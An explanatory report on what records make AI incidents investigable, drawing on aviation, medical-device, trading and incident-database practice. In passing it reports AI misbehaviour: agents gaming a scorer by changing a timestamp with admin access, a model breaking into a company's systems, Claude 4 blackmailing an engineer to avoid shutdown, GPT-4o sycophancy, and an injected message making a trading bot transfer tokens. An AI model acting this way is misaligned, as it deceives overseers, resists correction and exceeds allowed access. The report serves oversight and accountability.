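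The software planned to steer around the woman 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds it no longer could. Avoiding her would then have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. Uber had also built in a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms, and the car gave the driver no warning during that pause. At 0.2 seconds the car sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

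Other records show why the driver reacted so late. A camera facing the driver showed her looking down from about six seconds until one second before the impact, and her phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme.

The log does not show why the software mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle, but the investigators could explain most of the crash without knowing this. Uber's engineers could describe the rule that discarded earlier positions and the one-second pause, and the log showed both taking effect. This is encouraging for anyone investigating an AI agent, because a scaffold contains many such rules. The Claude Code bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning was a similar fault, and an assessor could find it without understanding the weights.

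Investigators might well have reached a different conclusion if the dashboard video had been their only record. In it, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. NTSB investigators visited the road at the same hour and found that visibility was considerably better than it appears in the video.

Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of its software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber could run this test only because it had stored what the sensors measured as well as what the software concluded. However, the result is weak evidence about the cause of the crash, because Uber ran the test itself and the new version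 contained many changes whose individual effects the test did not separate.

### Crash recorders in cars and robots

Uber had such detailed data because it was still developing the system. The crash recorder in an ordinary car stores much less. A US regulation, Part 563, specifies what a recorder must store if a manufacturer chooses to fit one, including the car's speed, whether the driver was braking, and how sharply the speed changed in the crash. The original rule required five seconds of data from before the crash, at two readings a second. In December 2024, the road safety regulator NHTSA raised this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, with a first compliance date of September 2027. In the European Union, all new cars have needed a recorder since July 2024.

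The longer recording will help investigators see how a driver got into trouble, but it would not have explained the Tempe crash, because these recorders were designed for human drivers and store nothing about what the car's software detected. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, adds a separate log of when the system was on and when it prompted the driver to take over. Investigators can use this log to establish whether the person or the system was supposed to be driving, but usually not to find out why the software drove badly.

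In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed a record closer to Uber's log. They argued that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of a flight recorder, storing what its sensors detected and relevant information about its internal state. They reasoned that accidents are bound to happen and that the public will trust robots only if somebody can find the causes.

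If a robot follows explicit rules, an entry in such a recorder showing which rule it applied may fully explain an action. When a neural network chooses the action, however, the recorder may store the inputs and the choice but little about how the network got from one to the other.

### Design files and the Therac-25

A medical device may injure someone years after its designers have moved to other jobs, so regulators require records of the design as well as of each device. In the US, manufacturers had to keep a "design history file", with the requirements, reviews, tests and approved changes that led to the finished product. On 2 February 2026, a new Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation based on the international standard ISO 13485 took effect, under which the file is called the design and development file. Manufacturers must also keep a medical device file, which describes how to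 make and check the product, and a record of each batch they produce.

The new regulation also ended an exemption that had let companies withhold internal audits and management reviews from FDA inspectors. These documents are the most likely to show what a company knew about a problem and when. Critics warned that auditors would write less frankly if inspectors could read their reports, an argument similar to the pilots' about voice recordings.

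Most devices also carry a unique device identifier. The first part of this code gives the manufacturer and model, and the second can give the batch, serial number or date of manufacture. For software that users download, the second part contains the version number, and the program must display the code on screen. A hospital that records the code can later tell which version it used to treat a patient. A similar identifier would have made the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 easier to investigate.

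Companies that keep FDA-required records electronically need an audit trail, which is a computer-generated log of who created, changed or deleted an entry and when. A correction must not hide the earlier entry.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows what can happen without such records. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the machine gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and several of them died. One programmer had written most of the software and left very little documentation. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the manufacturer could not reproduce the fault. It guessed that a switch had failed, changed the design, and said the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer.

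The overdoses continued. In March 1986, a machine in Tyler, Texas, stopped during a treatment and displayed "Malfunction 54". Its dose display indicated that the patient had received a small fraction of the prescribed dose, but he had received a huge overdose. The manufacturer's engineers tested the machine and again could not reproduce the fault, so the hospital put it back into use. Three weeks later it gave another patient a fatal overdose.

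This time, the hospital's physicist and the operator kept trying until they could produce the message at will. The error occurred when the operator typed the wrong treatment mode and corrected it within about eight seconds. A timestamped keystroke log would probably have pointed to this sequence after the first overdose in Tyler, and the second patient might have lived. Leveson and Turner recommend that developers design audit trails into software from the beginning.

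But a log of the doses alone would have made things worse, because it would have preserved the machine's mistaken reading. An assessor needs a record of what the operator did and how the machine responded, and preferably some independent evidence of the result. AI agents can leave the same kind of false reading, such as the false denials in Huyut's simulated bank.

### Following an order through the market

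On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. Regulators needed almost five months to publish an explanation, partly because each exchange kept its own data in its own format. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the exchanges to build what became the Consolidated Audit Trail. It records when a broker receives or creates an order, every later change or transfer, and the order's cancellation or execution. Brokers must keep the clocks they use for this within 50 milliseconds of official time so that regulators can work out the sequence of events across firms.

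The European Union requires more information about the algorithms. When an algorithm makes a trading decision, the firm must identify it in its report to the regulator with a code unique to that program or strategy. The firm must also record each material change to its trading software, including when it happened, who made it and who approved it. High-frequency trading firms must also keep records of all their orders, including cancelled ones.

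On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in a failure that shows why firms should record software changes. According to the SEC's order against the firm, a technician had installed new code on only seven of its eight servers. An obsolete function on the eighth sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes. The order records show what Knight bought and sold, but finding out why would require comparing the code on the eight servers.

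Knight also had a warning before the market opened. Its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The emails later became evidence of what Knight could have known, much as the 27 June alert has for OpenAI.

### What carries over to AI

Flight recorders run on every flight, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. AI developers can easily do the same, and OpenAI's search of old runs suggests that they should. But systems that record continuously usually delete old data as they go, so somebody has to stop the deletion when something goes wrong. Alaska Airlines had left this to two pilots who had just been through an emergency. It has since made dispatchers and maintenance controllers responsible too. A developer that deletes its logs after 30 days should likewise decide in advance who can stop the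 deletion, and should include someone outside the team whose system caused the problem.

Synchronised clocks and exact version numbers apply just as directly to AI records. With them, METR would not have had to estimate its timeline. Like a flight recorder, an AI system's log also needs protection, though more likely from the system itself than from fire. OpenAI's agents had administrator access to the server that held their messages. An agent's log should therefore be stored where the agent cannot reach it.

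AI developers would find the flight recorder's list of parameters much harder to copy. Engineers know from physics which quantities determine how an aircraft moves, yet they left the rudder off the list for decades. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models. In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) uses aviation as one model for investigating AI incidents, but notes that current tools for examining a model's internals cannot reliably explain why it produced an output. The evidence that an agent at OpenAI wanted to deceive the scorer was in the agents' written reasoning. No sensor could have recorded that intention, and a developer that logged only a list of chosen measurements would not have kept the reasoning.

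A developer can keep an exact copy of the text that goes into and comes out of a language model, because that text is already digital. A flight recorder, by contrast, samples a continuous world and misses whatever happens between samples or has no sensor. It makes sense to keep the whole text where possible, so that nobody has to guess now which details will matter later. The text will not capture everything, since some models reason without writing it down.

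AI systems also change much faster than aircraft. The FAA took more than seven years to act on the NTSB's request for longer voice recordings, and most of the aircraft in service when the request was made were probably still flying when the FAA acted. A rule that named particular features of an AI model would be out of date much sooner than that. Trading is a better guide because firms change their software often, and the European rules let them do so but require a record of each change. The FDA has taken a similar approach to AI-based medical devices by letting manufacturers get a plan for future changes approved in advance.

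Ortega would also give a government agency the power to obtain what it needs after a serious incident, including relevant documents and extensive access to the system. METR had no such power and depended on OpenAI's invitation.

The aviation list improved partly because investigators published what they could not find out. The NTSB names each investigation that lost its voice recording, and it repeated its request to the FAA until the rule changed. METR's account of the missing times and wiped transcripts could serve the same purpose for AI if developers other than OpenAI read it and change what they log.

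## What have incident databases and confidential reporting systems made possible?

Flight recorders help investigators explain accidents, but most dangerous flights land normally, and nobody examines their recorders. Regulators and other airlines usually learn of these near misses only if someone involved reports them.

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

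The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975. According to AOPA, an American pilots' association, the programme received no reports in six months. The FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licences, and the airline pilots' union told it that another body would have to receive the information. The FAA therefore paid NASA, which does not regulate airlines, to run the system. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

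### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others can report anything they consider unsafe, including their own mistakes, to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens after a report is submitted.

1. NASA stamps the report with the date and time. A strip at the top carries the reporter's name and address.
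2. Two analysts with experience in aviation screen the report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert, without names, to an organisation with the authority to fix it.
3. NASA combines reports of the same event and picks some for closer analysis. An analyst may phone the reporter to clear up details.
4. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of the report, removes identifying details from the account and destroys the original.
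5. The anonymous account goes into a public database.

Reporters need the strip to claim the limited immunity the FAA offers. If someone unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA will not impose a fine or suspend the person's licence, though it may still record the violation. The offer does not cover crimes, accidents or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

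The system received about 400 reports a month at first. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in all, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA has sent out more than 8,150 alerts, many of them about small, fixable problems. In 2023, for example, an alert led the FAA to find that two of its charts showed different directions for a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait, and the FAA arranged a correction. The reports have also contributed to larger changes, such as the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars crews from non-essential tasks and conversation during critical phases of flight.

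NASA cannot order anyone to fix a problem, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* notes that it does not verify the reports. NASA also destroys the original reports, so investigators cannot consult them later. This is acceptable in aviation because flight recorders, radar and maintenance files exist separately. An AI developer that copied ASRS without also keeping its transcripts would have its engineers' accounts of near misses but no way to check them.

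### Why counts are not rates

ASRS received 65,656 reports in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023. This does not mean that flying became 62% more dangerous, since the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet in 2020. NASA took the 2023 figure as a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

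*reports = amount of use × harmful events per use × share of those events that someone reports*

Readers usually want to know the middle quantity. To calculate it from a count of reports, they need the other two, which reporting systems rarely collect.

Counts of medical device reports in the United States can mislead. Manufacturers must tell the FDA when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. Hospitals have a narrower duty to report, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA has published these reports in a database called MAUDE. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that manufacturers submit 90% of them.

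Congress's auditors found in 1986 that hospitals reported fewer than 1% of device problems to the FDA. In 2019, Kaiser Health News revealed that the FDA had let manufacturers file many of the reports it did receive in a separate database closed to the public. For 2016, the FDA's public database, MAUDE, contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the closed database contained nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions, so a surgeon who had checked MAUDE would have thought the staplers far more reliable than they were.

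MAUDE reports often lack detail too. Many end with a statement that the manufacturer never got the device back and could not determine the cause. The FDA warns against calculating event rates from the database because the agency does not know how often people use each device.

In the English health service, most reports come from staff, who record an event on their hospital's own system, which passes it to a national one. The national system was the National Reporting and Learning System from 2003, and Learn from Patient Safety Events had replaced it by 2024. Staff send in more than two million reports a year, roughly 70% of them about events that caused no harm. The national team can therefore see many more near misses than the FDA, but the reports still leave out most of what goes wrong.

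In a study published in the *BMJ* in 2007, Sari and colleagues compared the case notes of 1,006 admissions to a large English hospital with the incidents that staff had reported. The two sources together revealed 324 incidents, of which staff had reported about 17%. Patients had come to harm in 110 admissions, and staff had reported only six of these. The case notes revealed far more than the reporting system did, even though doctors and nurses had written them to treat patients, not to study safety. OpenAI's search of its stored runs after the Hugging Face attack similarly found cases that nobody had noticed at the time.

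### Where AI incident databases get their entries

AI has no equivalent of ASRS, but three public collections gather incidents from published sources.

Anyone can submit an article to the AI Incident Database, and its editors also look for articles. Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026) explains that the database records public allegations of harm or near harm and does not rule on every claim. Each entry has a title, a date and a description of about 500 characters, and names the alleged developer, the deployer, the system involved and whoever was harmed. Editors attach the full text of the source articles, so the original wording remains available if a newspaper later changes or removes one.

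By the end of July 2026, the database listed 1,618 incidents, including 148 that editors had added since the beginning of May. Atherton (2026) warns in *AI Incident Roundup* against treating clusters in the list as a measure of how often harm occurs. For example, about 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo because Atherton came across manipulated election videos there and then searched back through the local press.

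The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes public submissions and relies largely on news. It covers disputes about systems as well as specific events, and had more than 850 entries in 2022. Agarwal and Nene (2025) point out in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC differ so much in structure and detail that researchers struggle to combine them.

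The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor had about 17,048 entries in mid-September 2026, about ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. The difference reflects what each one counts and how it searches. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects news articles automatically and uses AI to sort them. Its software labelled one article about possible espionage and disinformation a "hazard", but recorded that the article reported no actual harm. Another entry describes an experiment in which agents in a simulation developed their own shorthand.

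The OECD also notes that incidents have recently attracted more media attention while falling as a share of all AI news. That share is the wrong measure of safety because it could fall when companies announce more products, even if AI harmed more people than before.

### Do news-based entries reveal causes?

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, examined the main public incident databases. It found that entries usually name the system and the deployer but seldom give technical details, probably because journalists rarely have them.

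Recent entries in the AI Incident Database mostly support this. The database has no separate field for the prompt, the model's version or its reasoning. Of the 122 titles from Incident 1471 to Incident 1592, only one names a version of a language model, GPT-4o. The others name products, such as ChatGPT or Grok, that run on different models at different times. Titles are a crude test because the attached articles may give more detail, but an assessor who wanted to compare incidents by version would have to read them all.

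There are exceptions, mostly where the important input was public. One entry covers an incident in May 2026, when someone reportedly used a Morse code message on the social network X to make a trading bot linked to Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens. The entry comes close to explaining the incident because it identifies the kind of input that triggered the transfer. Another entry describes instructions to an AI system that someone had hidden in a Brazilian court filing. The entry on the company that Claude Opus 4.7 broke into gives the exact model version and describes what the model did in several runs, because Anthropic had published an account.

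The depth of an entry therefore depends mostly on what its source could see. Even shallow entries can help a regulator see what kinds of harm occur. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) uses the AI Incident Database to identify six ways in which AI systems come to cause harm, including deliberate misuse, harm by design and failures of the AI itself. This classification would not help an engineer work out why a particular agent deleted a file.

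### What CSET would put in a report

Dixon and Frase propose a standard set of fields for incidents that companies would have to report to an outside body.

| Component | What the report would contain |
|---|---|
| Type of event | Incident or near miss |
| Type of harm | Physical, environmental, financial, reputational or psychological harm, or harm to the public interest or to rights |
| Mechanism of harm | Technical factors, such as a malfunction, and other factors, such as misuse or weak governance |
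| Severity | How acute, long and frequent the harm was, how many people it reached, whether it fell on one group, whether they could opt out and whether anyone can put it right |
| Technical information | System card, model card and a datasheet on the training data |
| Context | Purpose, sector, dates, place, reporter and existing safeguards |
| Those involved | Provider, operator and deployer, and the people affected |
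| Response | What the organisation did afterwards |
| Ethical impact | An assessment using a UNESCO or OECD tool |

The list covers harm thoroughly but is weak on technical evidence. System cards, model cards and datasheets don't describe the incident itself, so reports of two unrelated incidents with the same model could contain identical technical information. The list has no explicit place for the prompt, the transcript or the settings in use. Dixon and Frase sensibly want an independent agency, similar to the NTSB, to uncover what the initial report leaves out. However, the agency could only find evidence that someone had kept.

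The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, has 29 criteria. Sidhu and colleagues note that it puts more weight on how people were using the system, how autonomous it was and whether several systems interacted. It also distinguishes direct causes from contributing factors and lets reporters describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. These details are useful, but the person filling in the form may not know them until an investigation is over.

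### Who should receive reports, and on what terms

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides. They identify seven choices that anyone designing a system for AI has to make:

- whether it exists for learning or for accountability
- who sends reports and who receives them
- whether it covers safety, security or violations of rights
- whether it takes in hazards and near misses or only actual harm
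- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory
- who may know the reporter's identity
- what happens after a report arrives

The choice between learning and accountability affects most of the other choices in designing a reporting system. A body that cannot punish anyone receives franker reports, but it cannot hold a company accountable for harm. Wei and Heim found that few systems achieve both learning and accountability, so a country that wants both may need two systems. Aviation has two, ASRS for confidential reports and the NTSB for accident investigations.

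Copying ASRS does not guarantee reports. NASA also runs a confidential system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be much more willing to take part. The developers compete fiercely and guard technical details. Unions help to run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, but most AI developers' staff have no union. Harm from a general-purpose model may also appear in a hospital, a bank or a school, and no single group of professionals would see all of it.

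### Linking a public entry to the evidence

A short entry can still help an assessor if it leads to a preserved file. The public needs to know what happened and how serious it was, while the transcripts may contain private data or working attack methods that nobody should publish. The entry would therefore need:

- an incident number that the developer and deployer also use in their own files
- the exact version of the model and scaffold
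- the start and end times of the runs involved, and their run numbers
- the name of whoever holds the evidence, and how long they have agreed to keep it

The entry on Claude Opus 4.7 gives only the date of disclosure. If it also gave run numbers and times, the company whose database the model entered could compare its own server logs with Anthropic's transcripts. An investigator would also know what to ask for and could tell if a run was missing.

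Some incident reporting forms already collect part of the information needed to link a report to a particular run. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template for reporting serious incidents has fields for the product's number in an EU database, its serial or batch number and its software version, which identify the product but not the run.

Citing an exact run number in a report can also expose the person who filed it. If only three engineers had access to the run, the number nearly identifies the reporter. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) suggests two channels, one for first-hand reports that a government body can validate and investigate, and another for engineers and whistleblowers who want to stay anonymous. Run numbers belong in the reports to the government body. An anonymous report could still prompt that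 body to ask the developer to preserve all runs from a certain week, which would protect the evidence without pointing to one person.

### Near misses, open-weight models and the problem of volume

The AI industry has already had a case similar to the United Airlines near miss. In the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff twice noticed agents using message boards. Other companies didn't hear about this, although Anthropic's models were also getting out of their tests. A shared system for reporting near misses might have led both companies to investigate sooner. Sidhu and colleagues found that no such system is widely used for AI.

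Collecting near misses requires a definition, and the existing ones conflict. Dixon and Frase define a near miss as an event in which harm nearly occurred but chance or an intervention prevented it. The AI Incident Database usually excludes events that a built-in safeguard stopped. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, editors count it as near harm, but if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, they usually do not. This keeps the public list manageable, but developers should record both kinds of event, because the robot's own shutdown is valuable evidence of a safeguard working and of the conditions that triggered it.

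Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, often cannot observe what happens when others use them. The deployer or the user holds any logs. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A system that took reports only from the largest developers could miss such a worm. Matias and Zhang recommend collecting reports from the whole supply chain.

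There is a good case for this even when a developer runs the model itself. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. People who report problems may not go to the developer or a regulator. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a public authority. The deployer of an AI system is therefore the most likely to hear about a problem first.

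The main objection to wider reporting is that there would be too many reports to read. Wei and Heim cite one estimate that near misses in hospitals are up to 300 times as common as events that cause harm. Dixon and Frase would require companies to report near misses but not hazards (unsafe conditions that have not yet led to an event), because hazard reports could overwhelm the system. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mandatory reporting initially cover only narrowly defined, severe events, with less serious harm reported voluntarily.

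The objection is serious, but ASRS shows that a large volume of reports is manageable if experienced people sort them. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. NASA classifies every report broadly and analyses only some in detail. A reporting system for AI would probably need software to do much of the first sorting, and METR's experience with its analysis agents suggests that people should check a sample of what the software sets aside.

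Gailmard and colleagues' narrow requirement seems the better place to start, provided that developers keep the evidence for near misses whether or not they have to report them. Any reporting threshold lets companies decide that an event falls below it. Wei and Heim describe American states that exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules. Companies then failed to report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. An AI developer could just as easily classify a serious event as minor, and an outsider could challenge that decision only if the developer had kept the transcripts.

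## Which records of training explain a model's behaviour later?

Transcripts can show what a model did and what it wrote while doing it. To find out why the model tends to act that way, an assessor usually has to look at its training, which may have finished months before anything went wrong.

### What to keep from each stage

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of web pages, books and code. In fine-tuning, it learns how to behave as an assistant from a much smaller set of example conversations. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward function is the rule that sets the score.

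| Stage | What to keep | What an assessor may want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Sources and dates of the data; filters, with samples of what they removed | Had the model already seen this text, test or dangerous method? |
| Fine-tuning | The examples and who or what wrote them; instructions to writers and raters; the raters' choices | Did the developer teach this behaviour, or fail to teach the right one? |
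| Reinforcement learning | Reward functions and graders; the simulated environments; a sample of transcripts with their scores | Did training reward this behaviour? |
| Every stage | Code and settings; saved copies of the weights; a list of changes; known faults and the decision on each | Which change caused it, and who knew? |

The developer needs to keep a copy of the pretraining text itself, not just a list of web addresses, because pages change and disappear. It also needs to keep samples of what its filters removed, since that text isn't in the final dataset. If a model helps someone make a poison, for example, an assessor may want to know whether the developer tried to remove material about poisons and how well the filter worked.

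A gap in the fine-tuning data can explain a fault. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude 4 models, like other companies' models, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations. Safety training might have encouraged the behaviour by accident, the model might have picked it up while training for other skills, or safety training might have had a gap, leaving the model to fall back on its pretraining, which included science fiction about dangerous AI. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, without the tools an agent uses.

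To test this, the team trained models on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, such improvements survived reinforcement learning. This evidence is good but indirect, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. The experiments required older models and their pretrained versions, which were available only because Anthropic had kept them.

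According to *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning data shows that a behaviour should occur but rarely shows where it should stop. Developers should therefore keep their instructions to writers and raters, which may be the only evidence of the intended limit. They should also record which model wrote any machine-generated examples, because reading the examples may not reveal why a behaviour arose. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model trained on number sequences produced by another model can acquire that model's preference for owls, even though an assessor could not find the cause by reading the sequences.

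For reinforcement learning, developers need to keep records of the training tasks as well as the reward function. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes how models can exploit loopholes in a task even when the reward function is correct. Similarly, the agent at OpenAI that took control of its machine to change a post's timestamp earned a reward for doing so. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks but finds it difficult to ensure that every task has a proper solution at the scale of its training runs. A dated list of known faults, with the decision to repair, remove or tolerate each one, would let an assessor distinguish faults that nobody had noticed from those the company had chosen to tolerate.

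How many transcripts to keep depends on how rare the behaviour is. Anthropic found that in about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused a reckless or dishonest act by reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. A random sample of 1,000 episodes would have a 78% chance of containing none of these cases. They were concentrated in a group of computer-use tasks, some of which had faults that removed the intended solution. A developer that cannot keep everything should therefore keep some transcripts from every type of task. It should also keep some from the beginning, middle and end of training, to show whether the behaviour became more or less frequent. In Mythos 5 it had become less frequent by the end, which suggests that the rewards were not steadily encouraging it.

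### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. An assessor could have done little with that explanation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, is much more useful. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal,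 which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". Ezell and colleagues use the case to show that the cause of a training fault may not be obvious even to the developer.

Testing each change separately could not have shown which changes caused the sycophancy. Suppose OpenAI made only the three changes it named: feedback, memory and newer data. Each can be present or absent, so there are eight possible versions of the model. Testing the old model, each change alone and all three together covers five versions and leaves out the three that combine two changes. If feedback and memory together caused the sycophancy, only a test of the version with just those two changes would show that the newer data did not contribute.

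Ten changes give 1,024 possible versions, far too many to train. An investigator would more likely start with the faulty combination and leave out one change at a time. This requires a change log (a dated list of what the developer altered, who altered it and why), a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before the update, and the data and reward settings behind each change. Having stored intermediate versions avoids much of the retraining. OpenAI had tested its changes separately, so it presumably had some of these versions.

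Outsiders didn't have even a summary of the changes. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected it to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

A year later, OpenAI managed to trace a much less serious fault to its source. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation, which used several kinds of record.

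OpenAI first found in usage data that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. It then went back to the outputs from reinforcement learning and compared answers to the same task with and without the creatures. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets.

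The model also mentioned goblins when nobody had chosen the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked these mentions through training and found that they became more common at nearly the same relative rate with and without the Nerdy prompt. It also found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's explanation is that the model learned the habit from one reward, produced more answers that mentioned goblins, and then learned from some of those answers in later fine-tuning.

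The comparison of rewards worked because OpenAI could examine the Nerdy reward separately. A record of the total score for each answer might not have shown which reward favoured goblins. Goblins were also easy to find by searching for the word. Sycophancy has no telltale word, so an investigator would need a classifier to find it, and the classifier would make mistakes.

GPT-5.5's training had already begun when the explanation was found, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding agent to keep the creatures out of its output. When a developer uses one model's outputs to train another, it needs to record where those outputs went, or it won't know which later models to check.

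### Who approved the release, and on what evidence?

Nobody could tell from GPT-4o's training data whether OpenAI should have released the update. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. An assessor who saw only those results would probably conclude that OpenAI had no warning.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process did not include a test for it. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions, but released it anyway. It has since called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a release even when the measurements look good.

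OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but its account omits who made the decision and how strongly the testers objected. The public may not need the names, but an investigator or a court would. They would also want the testers' original words, because people tend to remember a warning differently once they know it was right.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first included a few early environments designed to teach the model appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The second left these environments out and also penalised the model for asking the user unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs. Employees found it much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy. Anthropic released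 the second version.

Anthropic now regards leaving these environments out as a mistake. It later returned to a checkpoint from the middle of training and continued with a broader set of them. On a 1-to-10 scale for biased reasoning, where lower is better, the new version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The checkpoint let Anthropic test the effect of the environments after the fact. The original comparison was not a clean test because the two versions also had different rewards.

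To judge whether Anthropic's choice was reasonable at the time, an assessor would need the test results, the evidence of laziness and the staff's comments as they stood then. The later experiment shows that the decision was probably wrong, but not that anyone was careless.

Kierans and colleagues recommend that AI developers document each decision that trades one risk against another, and the reasons for it. They draw this recommendation from nuclear power, and cite research that found a habit of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan before the Fukushima disaster. A useful record of a release decision would identify the exact version, the evidence available, each objection and the answer to it, and the person who approved the release. Developers should write this record before the release, when nobody knows the outcome.

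### From datasheets to the Transparency Index

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed that every dataset should come with a document explaining why its creators made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what it is suitable for. The idea came from the datasheets that accompany electronic components. In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed a similar document for models, called a model card, which describes a model's intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people.

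Datasheets and model cards are reports rather than records. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to a system of records. It describes an internal audit during development, in which auditors define the scope, map the people involved, collect documents, test the system and reflect on the risks before release. The documents go into an "algorithmic design history file", modelled on the file that medical device makers keep. The auditors work for the company, so they have better access than outsiders but less independence. A complete file would also let an outsider check the auditors' work later.

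Companies now publish less about training than they did two years ago. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model.

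Part of the fall comes from changes to the Index itself. According to the project's own page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team made several indicators more demanding and assessed some companies for the first time. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing the computing power used in training, which it had published the year before.

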